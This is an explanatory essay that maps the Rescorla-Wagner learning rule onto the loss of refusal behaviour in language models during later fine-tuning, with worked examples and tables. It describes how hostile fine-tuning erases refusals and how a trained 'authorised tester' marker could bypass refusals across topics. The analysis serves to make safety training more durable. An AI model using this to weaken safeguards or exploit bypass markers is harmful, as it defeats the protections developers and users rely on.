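# The Rescorla-Wagner rule and the loss of safety training in AI models

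## The learning rule and the training of refusals

The Rescorla-Wagner rule is an equation from animal psychology that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 to describe how an animal learns to expect one event to follow another. Under the rule, the wider the gap between what the animal expected and what happened, the more it learns. The same equation had appeared in electrical engineering in 1960 as the Widrow-Hoff rule, or delta rule, for adjusting a simple pattern-sorting machine. That rule is an ancestor of the methods that train today's neural networks.

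The shared ancestry suggests a use for the rule in AI safety. Suppose a company trains a language model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions to make a nerve agent. A customer then trains the same model further on a few thousand summaries of insurance claims, which have nothing to do with nerve agents or refusing. The company would want to know whether the model still refuses, and whether the refusals would have lasted better if it had trained them for ten times as long. Psychologists have spent decades studying when learned responses last, mostly in animals, and their best-known equation might help answer these questions. Nobody seems to have fitted it directly to the decline of refusals under further training, so the evidence has to come from mathematics, animals, small networks, and experiments on language models that researchers designed for other purposes.

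### Pavlovian conditioning and the 1972 equation

A dog salivates at food without any training. If a bell repeatedly rings before the food arrives, the dog comes to salivate at the bell alone. This is Pavlovian conditioning, with the bell as the cue and the food as the outcome. Braun (2020), in *Lecture 9*, distinguishes it from instrumental conditioning, in which the animal has to act to get the outcome rather than experiencing it passively.

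*The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Siegel and Allan, 1996) describes how work in the late 1960s undermined the long-standing account that conditioning depends only on pairing. Rescorla argued that correlation mattered more than pairing, so a dog learns little from a bell if food is just as likely without it. Leon Kamin, at McMaster University in Canada, found that animals learn little about a new cue when another cue beside it already signals the outcome, an effect he named blocking. He suspected that animals learn about events only to the extent that the events surprise them. Rescorla and Wagner, by then both at Yale, expressed this idea mathematically and presented it to Kamin and others at a McMaster conference in May 1969. The written version, *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning* (Rescorla and Wagner, 1972), appeared in the conference volume.

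For each cue *i* present on a trial, the rule is:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢ β (λ − ΣV)

Vᵢ is the associative strength of the cue, a number for how strongly it predicts the outcome, and ΔVᵢ is the change in that number on one trial. The constant αᵢ is the cue's salience, between 0 and 1; a loud bell has a higher α than a faint one. The constant β, also between 0 and 1, is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. λ (lambda) is the maximum associative strength the outcome can support. It is higher for a more intense outcome and zero on a trial where no outcome comes. ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. The term in brackets is the prediction error, what occurred minus what the cues together predicted. The strengths of cues absent from the trial do not change.

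If αβ is 0.2, λ is 1 and the bell's associative strength starts at zero, the first pairing with food has an error of 1 and adds 0.2. The second has an error of 0.8 and adds 0.16, which brings the strength to 0.36. If the bell then rings without food, λ is 0, the error is negative and the strength falls. Psychologists call this decline extinction.

The 1972 rule was new in comparing λ with the summed strength of all the cues present. Earlier models, including the Bush-Mosteller model from which it descends, compared λ with the strength of each cue separately. *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (Barto and Sutton, 1981) works out and simulates an example that shows the difference. One cue, say a light, comes alone before an outcome of strength 0.4. On alternate trials, the light and a bell come together before an outcome of strength 0.6. Under the summed rule, the light settles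 at 0.4 and the bell at 0.2, because the bell accounts only for the part of the outcome that the light does not predict. If each cue had its own error, the bell would climb to 0.6 and the light would hover around 0.5, so their combined prediction would be nearly twice the actual outcome.

Rescorla and Wagner also counted the surroundings as a cue. The box in which a rat hears a tone has its own associative strength, which the prediction error changes along with the tone's. Siegel and Allan credit this with letting one equation cover both Rescorla's correlation results and Kamin's blocking. The surroundings matter for language models too, because much of the setting (the chat format, the developer's standing instructions) stays the same from one request to the next.

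### The same equation in engineering

In *Adaptive Switching Circuits*, Widrow and Hoff (1960) describe Adaline, a machine they built to sort simple geometric patterns. An operator set a pattern on a four-by-four grid of toggle switches, each worth +1 or −1, and set the desired output with another switch. The machine multiplied each of the sixteen signals by an adjustable weight, added the results and an adjustable constant, and showed the total on a meter. The operator read the error (desired output minus actual output) and turned each of the seventeen knobs by the same amount, in whichever direction reduced the error, so that each knob removed one seventeenth of it. Once the error was zero, the operator moved on to the next pattern.

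That procedure changes each weight by learning rate × input × error, with a learning rate of 1/17. In one run, Widrow and Hoff trained the machine on six patterns, versions of the letters T, G and F, and measured the squared errors on all six after every adjustment. They also noted a side effect that bears directly on whether refusals last. After the operator corrected the second pattern, the error on the first would be small but not necessarily still zero, because both patterns used the same weights.

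The procedure is a form of gradient descent, the general method of reducing an error by moving every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it fastest. Let xⱼ be 1 when cue *j* is present and 0 when it is absent, and take half the squared error on a trial:

E = ½ (λ − Σ Vⱼxⱼ)²

The slope of E with respect to one strength Vᵢ is −(λ − Σ Vⱼxⱼ) xᵢ. A step against the slope, with step size η, gives:

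ΔVᵢ = η (λ − Σ Vⱼxⱼ) xᵢ

For a cue that is present, this is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with η in place of αβ, and for an absent cue the change is zero, as the rule requires. When cues differ in salience, setting each present cue's input to the square root of its α instead of 1 makes ordinary gradient descent on the weights reproduce the 1972 equation. A cue's associative strength is then its weight times its input.

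For almost a decade hardly anyone connected the Rescorla-Wagner rule with the Widrow-Hoff rule. In a technical report of April 1981, Barto and Sutton, computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts, called the identity "a fact that is not generally realized" and matched weight to associative strength, input to cue, and the engineer's target to λ. *Toward a modern theory of adaptive networks* (Sutton and Barto, 1981), published in a psychology journal that year, also made the link and is the article psychologists usually cite for it. Barto and Sutton were struck by how different the rules' purposes were. Widrow and Hoff wanted a method for solving sets of linear equations, and the dependence of each cue's learning on the other cues was incidental to them. Rescorla and Wagner arrived at an algorithm for least-squares regression unintentionally, while looking for a compact description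 of animal data.

By 1995, according to *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model* (Miller, Barnet and Grahame, 1995), researchers were judging new network models of learning by whether they were equivalent to the 1972 rule. Dawson (2008) compared the rule with the perceptron, a close relative of Adaline, and found that the two can predict different results for the same conditioning experiment despite being formally equivalent. The way inputs are coded can also matter. In Adaline, a switch in the "off" position sends −1 and its weight still changes, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner rule leaves the associative strength of an absent cue unchanged. Saying that a neural network "follows" the rule can therefore mean different things, depending on the version.

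### How a language model learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network, typically with billions of weights, whose basic task is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, developers run it over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights by gradient descent after each batch. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Although this differs from squared error, the delta rule's bracketed term, outcome minus prediction, still appears at the network's output. The push on a token's output score is 1 minus its predicted probability if that token came next, and 0 minus its predicted probability otherwise.

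A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it is given, including text that asks for something dangerous. To make it an assistant that declines such requests, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning meant to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave safely. It has two main forms, and most developers use both. In one, developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a written refusal, and train the model to reproduce the refusal word by word. In the other, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a human or an automatic grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable.

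A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to give the help requested. To measure how well refusals persist after further training, researchers send the model a fixed set of harmful requests before and after that training and count how many it answers. The share it answers is the harmful-compliance rate, which papers often call the attack success rate even when no one has attacked the model. If a model answers 4 of 100 such requests before further training and 40 after it, the rate has risen from 4% to 40%.

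The further training may be hostile, with examples that pair harmful requests with compliant answers, or benign, like the insurance summaries, with no harmful content and no intent to weaken refusals. It may change every weight in the model or only a few. The most common method for training fewer weights is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA of rank 8 trains two thin matrices with a total of 65,536 numbers and adds their product to the original matrix.

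### From cues to requests

The vocabulary of conditioning carries over to refusals roughly as follows.

| Conditioning | Rescorla-Wagner rule | Delta rule | Training of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | cue *i*, present or absent | input xᵢ | a feature of the request or its setting |
| Associative strength | Vᵢ | weight | how far that feature pushes towards refusing |
| Combined expectation | ΣV | output | the model's current tendency to refuse |
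| Outcome | λ | target | the reply in the training data: 1 for a refusal, 0 for an answer |

The response is salivation in the dog and refusal in the model. The second and third columns match exactly. The last column is an analogy, and some parts of it fit better than others.

The analogy is weakest where it treats a refusal, which is an action, as a prediction. In Pavlov's experiments, the food arrives whether or not the dog salivates, and V represents the dog's prediction of the food. Rescorla described conditioning in 1988 as "the learning of relations among events", through which an animal comes to represent its surroundings. A model that declines to explain nerve agents is acting rather than predicting an event, which looks much more like instrumental learning.

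Whether the learning is instrumental matters less for training on written examples. Barto and Sutton addressed the same worry about the perceptron, which people often regarded as a model of instrumental learning because its error depends on its response. They argued that if the environment supplies the correct response every time, the machine can work out the error itself. It then does what a Rescorla-Wagner learner does, comparing its output with the correct one and adjusting until they agree. Training on written refusals has this form, because the target is the same whatever the model would have said.

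Reinforcement learning does not have the form of the Rescorla-Wagner rule, because the score depends on the answer the model gave and nobody supplies the right one. Barto and Sutton reserved the term instrumental conditioning for feedback that depends on the response in a way no general trick can remove. Many reinforcement-learning methods do use a prediction error, since they subtract an expected score from the score received, but the error is about reward and not about whether to refuse. The rule's predictions should therefore be more trustworthy for refusals learned from examples than for refusals learned from scores, and commercial models usually have a mix of both.

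The rule's cues also match language models less closely than they match conditioning experiments. The rule takes the list of cues as given, which is reasonable when an experimenter chooses the bell and knows when it rang. A language model builds its own internal features during pretraining, including any that represent harmfulness, and later training can change them.

Even so, the mapping separates two situations that are easy to confuse. Hostile fine-tuning resembles extinction because the harmful request appears again, but the target is now an answer instead of a refusal. Benign fine-tuning has no such neat counterpart, since the harmful request never appears. If refusals weaken anyway, the rule implies that the damage comes through whatever the insurance summaries and the nerve-agent request have in common.

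The word "unlearning" can also cause confusion. People sometimes use it for the loss of refusals after further training, which the developer did not intend. In machine learning it more often means machine unlearning, which is training that deliberately removes particular knowledge or abilities from a model, such as knowledge of how to culture a pathogen. Developers want refusals to survive later training and removed knowledge to stay gone. It is clearer to use "unlearning" only for deliberate removal and to call the other the loss of safety training. A low test score is ambiguous in both cases, because the refusals or knowledge may still be in the weights and could return after a little retraining.

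## What the rule predicts about keeping and losing a behaviour

The Rescorla-Wagner rule is simple enough to solve by hand, so it yields definite predictions about how long a learned behaviour should last. Psychologists worked out most of these predictions for animals. The predictions about refusal below depend on the equation and on the analogy between an animal's cues and the features of a request.

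### One cue

Take a single cue, an outcome of strength 1 and a combined learning rate αβ of 0.1. Each trial closes a tenth of the remaining gap between prediction and outcome, so after *n* trials the associative strength is:

V = 1 − 0.9ⁿ

Ten trials bring V to 0.65 and fifty bring it to 0.995. Another 450 trials can add only the missing 0.005.

If the outcome then stops coming, each trial removes a tenth of the remaining strength. Starting from 1, V after *n* trials is 0.9ⁿ. After ten trials, V is 0.35 to two decimal places, whether it started at 1 or 0.995. The 450 extra training trials delay the decline by about a twentieth of one trial.

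The rule's first prediction is that overlearning, or further training on the same examples once the error is close to zero, does almost nothing to strengthen a behaviour or slow its later loss.

A company that trained its refusals for ten times as long would therefore have wasted its money, provided the shorter training had already brought the error close to zero. (Cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero, which weakens this argument for real language models.)

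In the rule, V is also the only record of a cue's past. A bell that has been paired with food 500 times and then presented 500 times without it ends up with a V of zero, the same as a bell the dog has never heard. If extinction stops early, with V at 0.35, relearning starts from about where the original learning stood after four trials, and the earlier training gives no other advantage.

Prediction 2: extinction erases. Nothing returns without retraining, and relearning from zero is as slow as the first learning.

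Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, proves a version of this for DeltaNet, a type of network layer that uses the delta rule to store associations while it processes a text. Once the layer has extinguished a response, the response stays extinguished however much text follows, as long as that text does not overlap with the extinguished cue. Pavlov had concluded the opposite about extinguished responses in his dogs. Prediction 2 also needs amending once the surroundings count as a cue.

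### Training on one request changes the response to another

With several features, write the input as a list of numbers **x**, one per feature, and the weights as a list **w**. The output is the dot product **w**·**x**: multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. A training step on **x** changes the weights by learning rate × error × **x**. The output for some other input **p** therefore changes by:

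change in response to **p** = learning rate × (**x**·**p**) × error

When features are either present (1) or absent (0), **x**·**p** is the number of features the two inputs share. If an insurance summary and a request for a nerve agent shared none, training on any number of summaries would leave the refusal unchanged. The change also depends on the error, which is largest when the new training begins and shrinks as the model fits the new data, so most of the damage happens early.

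Prediction 3: a refusal weakens only through features it shares with the new data, and it weakens fastest at the start.

The same formula gives the limit on step size. If **p** is **x** itself, each step multiplies the error on **x** by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the squared length of **x** (the sum of its squared features). When that product is between 0 and 1, the error shrinks smoothly. At exactly 1, the error vanishes in a single step, as it did in Adaline. Between 1 and 2, the output overshoots the target and alternates above and below it as it converges. Above 2, every step makes the error larger, and the weights diverge. The original Rescorla-Wagner rule also diverges when the product exceeds 2. If αβ is 0.2 for every cue, eleven cues presented together give a product of 2.2, and the rule predicts that the animal's expectations will swing more widely with each trial.

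For training on many different inputs, the corresponding condition in Solo (2019) is that the learning rate times the largest eigenvalue of the inputs' correlation matrix must stay below 2. That eigenvalue measures how strongly the inputs line up along their most common direction. The condition guarantees stability only on average, and the weights keep jittering around the solution. *LMS learning algorithms* likewise concludes that the delta rule, applied one example at a time to a fixed set of examples, does not converge in general. It does converge with small steps when some set of weights fits every example exactly, as in the example that follows.

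### A worked example

Suppose all requests share a feature *s*, such as the chat format, and harmful requests also have a feature *h*. Each benign request has *s* plus one feature of its own, such as the insurance claim it describes. The target is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, and all weights start at zero.

If we train refusals on harmful requests only, each step adds the same amount to *s* and *h*, because both are always present, and training ends with 0.5 on each. These add up to a refusal strength of 1 for a harmful request. A benign request the model has never seen has a refusal strength of 0.5, which comes from *s* alone.

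Next, fine-tune the model to answer 100 distinct benign requests, repeating them until every error is gone. Each step changes *s* and the request's own feature by equal amounts, so the total change in *s* equals the sum of the 100 individual weights. At the end every benign request has an output of 0, which means that each individual weight is −*s*. This gives:

*s* − 0.5 = −100*s*, so *s* = 0.5 / 101 ≈ 0.005

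The weight on *h* stays at 0.5 because *h* never appeared. Refusal of harmful requests still falls from 1 to about 0.505, even though none of the requests in this phase were harmful.

Varied benign requests lower refusal more than repeated ones. With *m* distinct benign requests, refusal ends at 0.5 + 0.5/(*m* + 1). Repeating a single insurance summary until the model fits it perfectly lowers refusal to 0.75, and further copies change nothing. Four different summaries lower it to 0.6, and adding more never takes it below 0.5.

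The rule's fourth prediction is that training on benign data can remove only the part of a refusal that depends on features harmful requests share with benign ones.

In hostile fine-tuning, *h* is present and the target is now 0, so both weights fall together, with no such floor, until the refusal is gone.

The height of the floor depends on how safety training divided the refusal between *s* and *h*, and the split need not be even. Pavlov noticed that a cue gains less strength when another cue accompanies it, an effect he called overshadowing. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the more salient cue takes the larger share. If the chat format were four times as salient as the harmful content, *s* would end safety training at 0.8 and *h* at 0.2. The model would refuse harmful requests as reliably as with an even split, but benign fine-tuning could remove four fifths of the refusal.

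The floor also depends on benign data being free of the harmful feature *h*, and real data may not be. Questions about killing a computer process or about lethal doses of a medicine probably have some features in common with dangerous requests. If each of the 100 benign requests had *h* at a fifth of its full strength, refusal would fall from 1 to about 0.31 instead of 0.505.

### Why contrasting examples help

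Suppose safety training had also included one benign request whose target was an answer. Let *a* be the total that the harmful examples add to each of *s* and *h*, and *c* the total that the benign example adds to each of *s* and its own feature. The output for a harmful request is then 2*a* + *c*, which must equal 1, and the output for the benign request is *a* + 2*c*, which must equal 0. This gives *a* = 2/3 and *c* = −1/3, so *s* is 1/3 and *h* is 2/3.

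This model also refuses harmful requests with strength 1, so a test before fine-tuning would show no difference. Fine-tuning on the same 100 new benign requests reduces *s* from 0.333 to 0.003, but refusal falls only to about 0.67. If the safety training had included ten answered benign requests, refusal would fall to 0.92, and with a hundred it would fall to 0.99.

The fifth prediction is that refusal is better protected when safety training also includes benign requests that the model answers. These contrasting examples shift refusal from features that harmful and benign requests share to features that mark a request as harmful, so later training on benign requests has less refusal to remove.

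Repeating the harmful examples cannot do this. Ten times as much training on harmful requests alone still leaves *s* and *h* at 0.5 each. Under the rule, the company with the insurance customer should have spent its money on different examples instead of more passes through the same ones.

The table shows how refusal of a harmful request changes over a single pass of further training at a learning rate of 0.1. "Harm-only" safety training used only harmful requests, while "mixed" training also included one benign request that was answered.

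| Further examples | Benign data, after harm-only safety training | Benign data, after mixed safety training | Hostile data, after either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Each request has two features, so the step-size product at this rate is 0.2 and the floors hold. At a rate of 1.2 the product would be 2.4. One benign request would push *s* from 0.5 to −0.1 and lower refusal to 0.4, below the supposed floor, and each repetition of that request would increase the prediction error. Prediction 4 therefore holds only for reasonably small steps.

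The order of training causes the loss. A model trained on the harmful and benign requests mixed together would learn to refuse all the harmful ones and answer all the benign ones, since nothing in the data conflicts. Order matters because the Rescorla-Wagner rule doesn't update absent cues. When the model learns that *s* alone does not call for a refusal, the rule leaves the strength of *h* unchanged, whereas a learner that kept track of its earlier evidence would conclude that *h* must have been what called for one.

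Animals sometimes do better than the rule predicts. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* describes experiments in which learning about one cue changes the response to an absent cue that had earlier appeared with it. It explains these results with a probabilistic version of the rule, which also tracks how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties are related. In the worked example, with negligible noise, the first benign request would move that learner's weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 1/3 and 2/3, and refusal would stay at 1. Qiao uses the same difference to distinguish DeltaNet from layers that re-solve the whole regression problem at every step.

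### Effects that depend on earlier learning

The worked example began with all weights at zero. The rule is famous among psychologists for several effects that the summed error produces when some cues already have strength. Each effect has a counterpart in a model's refusals.

The rule gives an exact size for Kamin's blocking effect. After *p* trials with a cue A alone at a learning rate of 0.1, the remaining error is 0.9ᵖ, and a new cue B beside it can gain only that fraction of what it would have gained beside an untrained cue. Qiao proves that the fraction blocked, 1 − 0.9ᵖ at this rate, does not depend on how many trials A and B then have together. Ten trials with A block 65% of the learning about B, and fifty block 99.5%. (Qiao also found blocking in attention layers after training them.)

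Suppose every safety-training example includes standing instructions to decline dangerous requests, and the model already follows them. The error is then near zero, so training barely strengthens the link between a request's harmful content and refusal. The model would refuse perfectly in tests that include the instructions, but might answer freely once a customer removed them. Obvious words could have the same effect. If "nerve agent" already triggers a refusal, examples that contain it teach the model little about the subtler signs of danger around it.

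In overexpectation, more training with the outcome weakens the response. If cues A and B are trained separately until each has a strength of 1, then presented together with the usual outcome, the combined prediction is 2 but the outcome is 1. The error of −1 lowers each cue's strength to 0.5. The textbook gives the example of a barista who gets a dollar from each of two regular customers, expects two dollars when they arrive together, and lowers both expectations after receiving only one. *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning* (Rescorla, 2003) reports that Lattal and Nakajima found the effect in rats. They paired a light and two sounds separately with food, then presented the light and one of the sounds together with the same food. Afterwards, the rats responded far less to that sound than to the other one.

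In the counterpart, a developer would train refusals separately for weapons and for malware, then add refused requests that involve both. The added training should weaken refusal of each topic alone. The chat format reduces this effect because both kinds of request share it. If the shared format is a feature *s*, separate training gives *s* a strength of 2/3 and each topic 1/3, so a combined request totals 4/3 rather than 2. Training on combined requests then lowers the strength of refusal for either topic alone from 1 to 0.78.

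Conditioned inhibition gives a cue negative strength. If the outcome occurs with A alone but not with A and B together, the only solution is a strength of 1 for A and −1 for B. In refusal training, B might be a marker that identifies authorised safety testers, with the developer training the model to answer when the marker is present. The marker would then subtract 1 from the strength of any refusal, even on topics where the model never saw the marker during training, so anyone who learned it could use it to bypass refusals across topics.

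An inhibitor can also strengthen a refusal. Suppose the developer later trains the model to refuse A even with the marker present. The starting total is 0, so the error is 1, and training raises both weights until A is at 1.5 and the marker at −0.5. Psychologists call this superconditioning, and Rescorla found it in pigeons. A visual cue gained strength when he paired it with an inhibitory noise, even though the food that followed was a weaker reward than the birds had received before. Similarly, training a model to refuse prompts designed to defeat its refusals can raise a refusal's strength above 1, which ordinary repetition cannot do. With a single cue and a rate of 0.1, hostile training takes seven examples to bring a strength of 1 below 0.5, and eleven to bring a strength of 1.5 below 0.5.

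If an inhibitor with a strength of −1 is presented alone, with no outcome, the error is 0 − (−1) = 1, so the rule predicts that the inhibition will fade. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 4 Summary*, which accompanies a textbook on learning, lists this among the rule's incorrect predictions. Networks might therefore differ from animals in whether an inhibitor, such as an authorised-tester marker, loses its power through use on harmless requests.

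### Protection from extinction and the role of context

An inhibitor can also protect a response from extinction. If cue A has a strength of 1 and appears with an inhibitor of strength −1, their combined prediction is 0. Withholding the outcome then produces no error, so A keeps its full strength. In the same way, hostile fine-tuning that always included the authorised-tester marker would leave refusals intact when the marker is absent.

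The inhibitor can form during extinction itself. Suppose a dog learns in one room that a bell predicts food, and the bell reaches a strength of 1. Extinction then takes place in another room, which starts at 0 and is as salient as the bell. Bell and room share the error equally, so the bell falls to 0.5 and the room to −0.5. The total is 0 and the dog stops salivating, but the bell still has a strength of 0.5 when the dog is taken elsewhere. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, use this mechanism to explain why fear returns after therapy. In their account, the surroundings become a safety signal, which prevents the threat association from being completely erased.

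Examples in a fine-tuning dataset often share a context, such as a fixed template. If we add a feature *t* to the harm-only case, present in all 100 benign examples and absent from safety training, the rule assigns half of the loss in refusal to the template. Refusal of a harmful request then falls to 0.50 inside the template but only to 0.75 outside it. A safety test in the customer's own format would therefore produce a different result from one in the original chat format, even though the model is the same.

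Prediction 2 therefore holds as stated only when the cues at the later test are the same as during extinction. A change of surroundings can bring back part of the response without retraining. The passage of time can do this only if it changes the surroundings, because the equation has no term for time. If the surroundings also occur without the bell or the outcome, their inhibition fades, the bell loses more strength on each trial, and erasure eventually becomes complete.

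The claim about relearning still holds after the amendment. In the extinction room, the bell and room together total 0, and each new pairing with food shrinks the error by the same factor as it would for two new cues, so the hidden 0.5 does not speed up relearning. The rule can account for a response that returns in a new place, but not for faster relearning from zero in the old one.

Because the surroundings take on negative strength during extinction, the rule also predicts that cues extinguished separately will weaken further if they are then extinguished together. If two equally strong cues are extinguished separately in the same new surroundings, each keeps a strength of 0.67, and the surroundings fall to −0.67. When the cues are presented together, the total is 0.67, so the response reappears, and further extinction reduces each cue to 0.44. Hostile data that combined several kinds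 of harm in one request should therefore weaken refusals more than data that kept them apart. Paskewitz and colleagues simulated this effect, known as deepened extinction. The rule predicts that combining three cues protects against the return of fear more than combining two, but they note that McConnell and colleagues found less protection with three.

### From strength to behaviour

All these predictions concern associative strength, which nobody observes directly. Psychologists instead count drops of saliva or pecks at a lit key, and AI researchers count refusals. *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals* (Pearce and Bouton, 2001) points out that the rule does not specify how strength turns into behaviour.

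Even in pigeons, behaviour can fail to show what has been learned. Rescorla paired an orange light and a tone with the same grain. The birds pecked at the light but not at the tone, which suggested they had learned nothing about the tone. But when he trained the birds on new lights, with either the orange light or the tone in place of grain, the tone worked as well as the orange light.

The simplest way to link strength to refusals is a threshold. Suppose the model refuses whenever the strength is above 0.6 and answers otherwise. In the worked example, benign fine-tuning takes the harm-only model to 0.505, so its harmful-compliance rate goes from 0% to 100%, while the mixed model, at 0.67, stays at 0%. Both models would keep all their refusals if the threshold were 0.5 and lose them all if it were 0.7. A bound on the loss of strength therefore doesn't limit the loss of behaviour, and the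 rule gives no way to choose the threshold in advance.

Real requests would presumably differ in how strongly they show the harmful feature, so they would cross the threshold at different times and compliance would climb gradually. A fitted curve is therefore weak evidence for the rule, since a suitable spread of requests could reproduce almost any curve. Comparisons between models are safer evidence. In the example, the mixed model never loses its refusals before the harm-only model does, whatever threshold the two share.

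A threshold also makes it harder to test whether extinction erases learning, because a response can disappear while much of its strength remains. *Compound Stimulus Presentation Does Not Deepen Extinction in Human Causal Learning* describes an experiment designed around the possibility that two extinguished cues, each too weak to produce a response alone, might together cross the threshold. Relearning can look fast for the same reason. At a rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.6, the original safety training needs five harmful examples to produce refusals, but the harm-only model at 0.505 needs only one to restore them. Under the rule, relearning from a strength of zero can't be faster than the original learning, but a model that refuses nothing may still have a strength well above zero.

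Prediction 1 needs the same care, because overlearning means training that continues after *performance* has stopped improving. With a single cue, a rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.6, refusals become perfect at the ninth example, when the strength is only 0.61. If training stopped there, a single hostile example would end the refusals. It would take five hostile examples after fifty training examples, and still five after five hundred.

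## How deep networks depart from the rule

The Rescorla-Wagner rule describes a learner with one layer of weights and a squared error. A language model has dozens of layers, and developers usually train it on cross-entropy loss. Part of the rule's arithmetic still applies to a language model, but several of its predictions about refusals need correcting.

### Similarity times error

Under the rule, a training step on one input changes the response to another by learning rate × shared features × error. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive the counterpart for a network of any depth. After one small step on a training example, the log-probabilities that the network assigns for some other input change by approximately:

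change = −η × A × K × G

G is the predicted probability of each token minus its target, which is the prediction error with its sign reversed. K measures the similarity between the training example and the other input. It is the product of two sets of slopes, one for each input, that describe how the network's output scores change with every weight. A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. In a one-layer network with a single output, the slope for each weight is the input feature attached to it, so K becomes the dot product of the two inputs and the formula reduces to the Rescorla-Wagner rule.

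Researchers call K the empirical neural tangent kernel. In a very wide network trained in very small steps, K hardly changes during training. The network then behaves like a linear model whose cues are the slopes, which is called the linearised regime. The rule's predictions about shared cues apply there almost unchanged, except that every request now has as many cues as the model has weights.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate similarity with handwritten digits. Training a small network on a picture of a 4 makes it more likely to answer "4" for other 4s and for 9s, which look similar. Its answers for pictures that look very different from a 4 hardly change.

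They then fine-tuned language models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion weights on 5,000 prompts and their preferred replies. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability each model assigned to various other replies to 500 of the prompts. Rephrasings of the trained reply, and even unrelated English sentences, became more probable at first and less probable later, although the model never trained on them. While the error was large, their similarity to the trained reply raised their probability. As the error shrank, this effect faded, and the trained reply took probability from everything else. Scrambled words, which are not very similar to the trained reply, lost probability from the start.

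In these experiments, rephrasings that kept the format of the trained reply but changed its meaning usually ended up more probable than those that kept the meaning but changed the format. If format generally affects models this strongly, a large part of a refusal may depend on the chat format that harmful and benign requests share, and benign fine-tuning can remove that part.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same equation to over-refusal, in which a model declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It simplifies the problem by following only the first token of the reply. This is reasonable because a reply that opens with "I can't" is usually a refusal.

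### Forgetting one task while learning another

The amount of forgetting can be calculated exactly for linear models. In *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) study a learner that trains on one set of examples until the error is zero, then moves to the next set without seeing the first again. When each set contains a single example, the learner's update is the delta rule with a step that removes the whole error at once, as Adaline's operator did. The results also apply to deep networks in the linearised regime.

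The learner in this analysis has more weights than it needs, so many settings of the weights fit any one task perfectly. Gradient descent stops at the one nearest to where it started. The analysis also assumes that a single setting of limited size fits all the tasks, so any forgetting is due only to the order in which the tasks are learned.

How much the learner can forget depends on the angles between the directions that the two tasks' inputs span. After one pass through both tasks, it is guaranteed to have forgotten nothing only if every such angle is 0 or 90 degrees. At 90 degrees, training on the second task doesn't change the weights the first one uses, and at 0 degrees, both tasks constrain the same weights to the same values. For an angle θ in between, the worst possible forgetting is ½ cos²θ sin²θ, which peaks at 45 degrees.

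In the insurance example, a harmful request that shares one of its two features with a single benign summary is at 60 degrees to it. Fitting that summary reduces refusal by 0.25, the squared cosine of the angle. With 100 different summaries, the angle between the harmful request and the space they span is about 45 degrees, and the loss is 0.495. More refusal would be lost at smaller angles. Refusing one request while answering a nearly identical one requires very large weights, which Evron and colleagues' limit on size excludes. Hostile fine-tuning violates their assumption whatever the size of the weights, since no weights can make a model both refuse and answer the same request.

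Forgetting can be much worse over longer sequences of tasks. Evron and colleagues construct a sequence in which each task closely resembles the one before it, but the last is almost at right angles to most of the others. By the end, the learner has forgotten nearly everything. A model that goes through many customers' fine-tuning runs might decline in a similar way, even if no single run looks dangerous.

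Forgetting falls when the learner returns to old tasks. If it cycles through the same two tasks ten times, the worst-case forgetting falls from 0.125 to about 0.009, and the angle between tasks that causes the most forgetting drops from 45 degrees to about 13. With more tasks, the worst case still shrinks towards zero as the cycles continue. If the tasks come in random order, the guaranteed limit on forgetting does not depend on the number of tasks. These results for linear models support mixing safety examples back into later training.

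### Training that never finishes

Under squared error, overlearning adds almost nothing because the error soon reaches zero. But under cross-entropy loss, further training continues to strengthen refusals because the probability of a refusal approaches 1 without reaching it.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a single output score, or logit, *z*, which gives a refusal probability of *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Ren and Sutherland show that when only the final layer learns, each score changes by step size × (target − probability). Measure training in units of learning rate × steps, and write *t* for the number of units. In the limit of small steps, training towards refusal gives:

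d*z*/d*t* = 1 − *p*, so *z* + eᶻ = *t* + 1 when *z* starts at 0

After 1,000 units the logit *z* is about 6.90. If the target then switches to answering, the logit falls at a rate of *p*. It returns to 0, where the model refuses half the time, after *z* + 1 − e⁻ᶻ units, or about 7.90.

| Units of refusal training | Logit reached | Refusal probability | Opposite training to return to 50% | Same, under squared error |
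|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 89.8% | 3.06 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 99.0% | 5.56 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 99.9% | 7.90 | 0.69 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 99.99% | 10.21 | 0.69 |

Under squared error, the strength halves in 0.69 units of hostile training (the natural logarithm of 2), however long the original training lasted. Under cross-entropy, each tenfold increase in the original training makes the refusals last about 2.3 units longer. Increasing it from 100 units to 1,000, for example, makes them last only 42% longer under hostile training.

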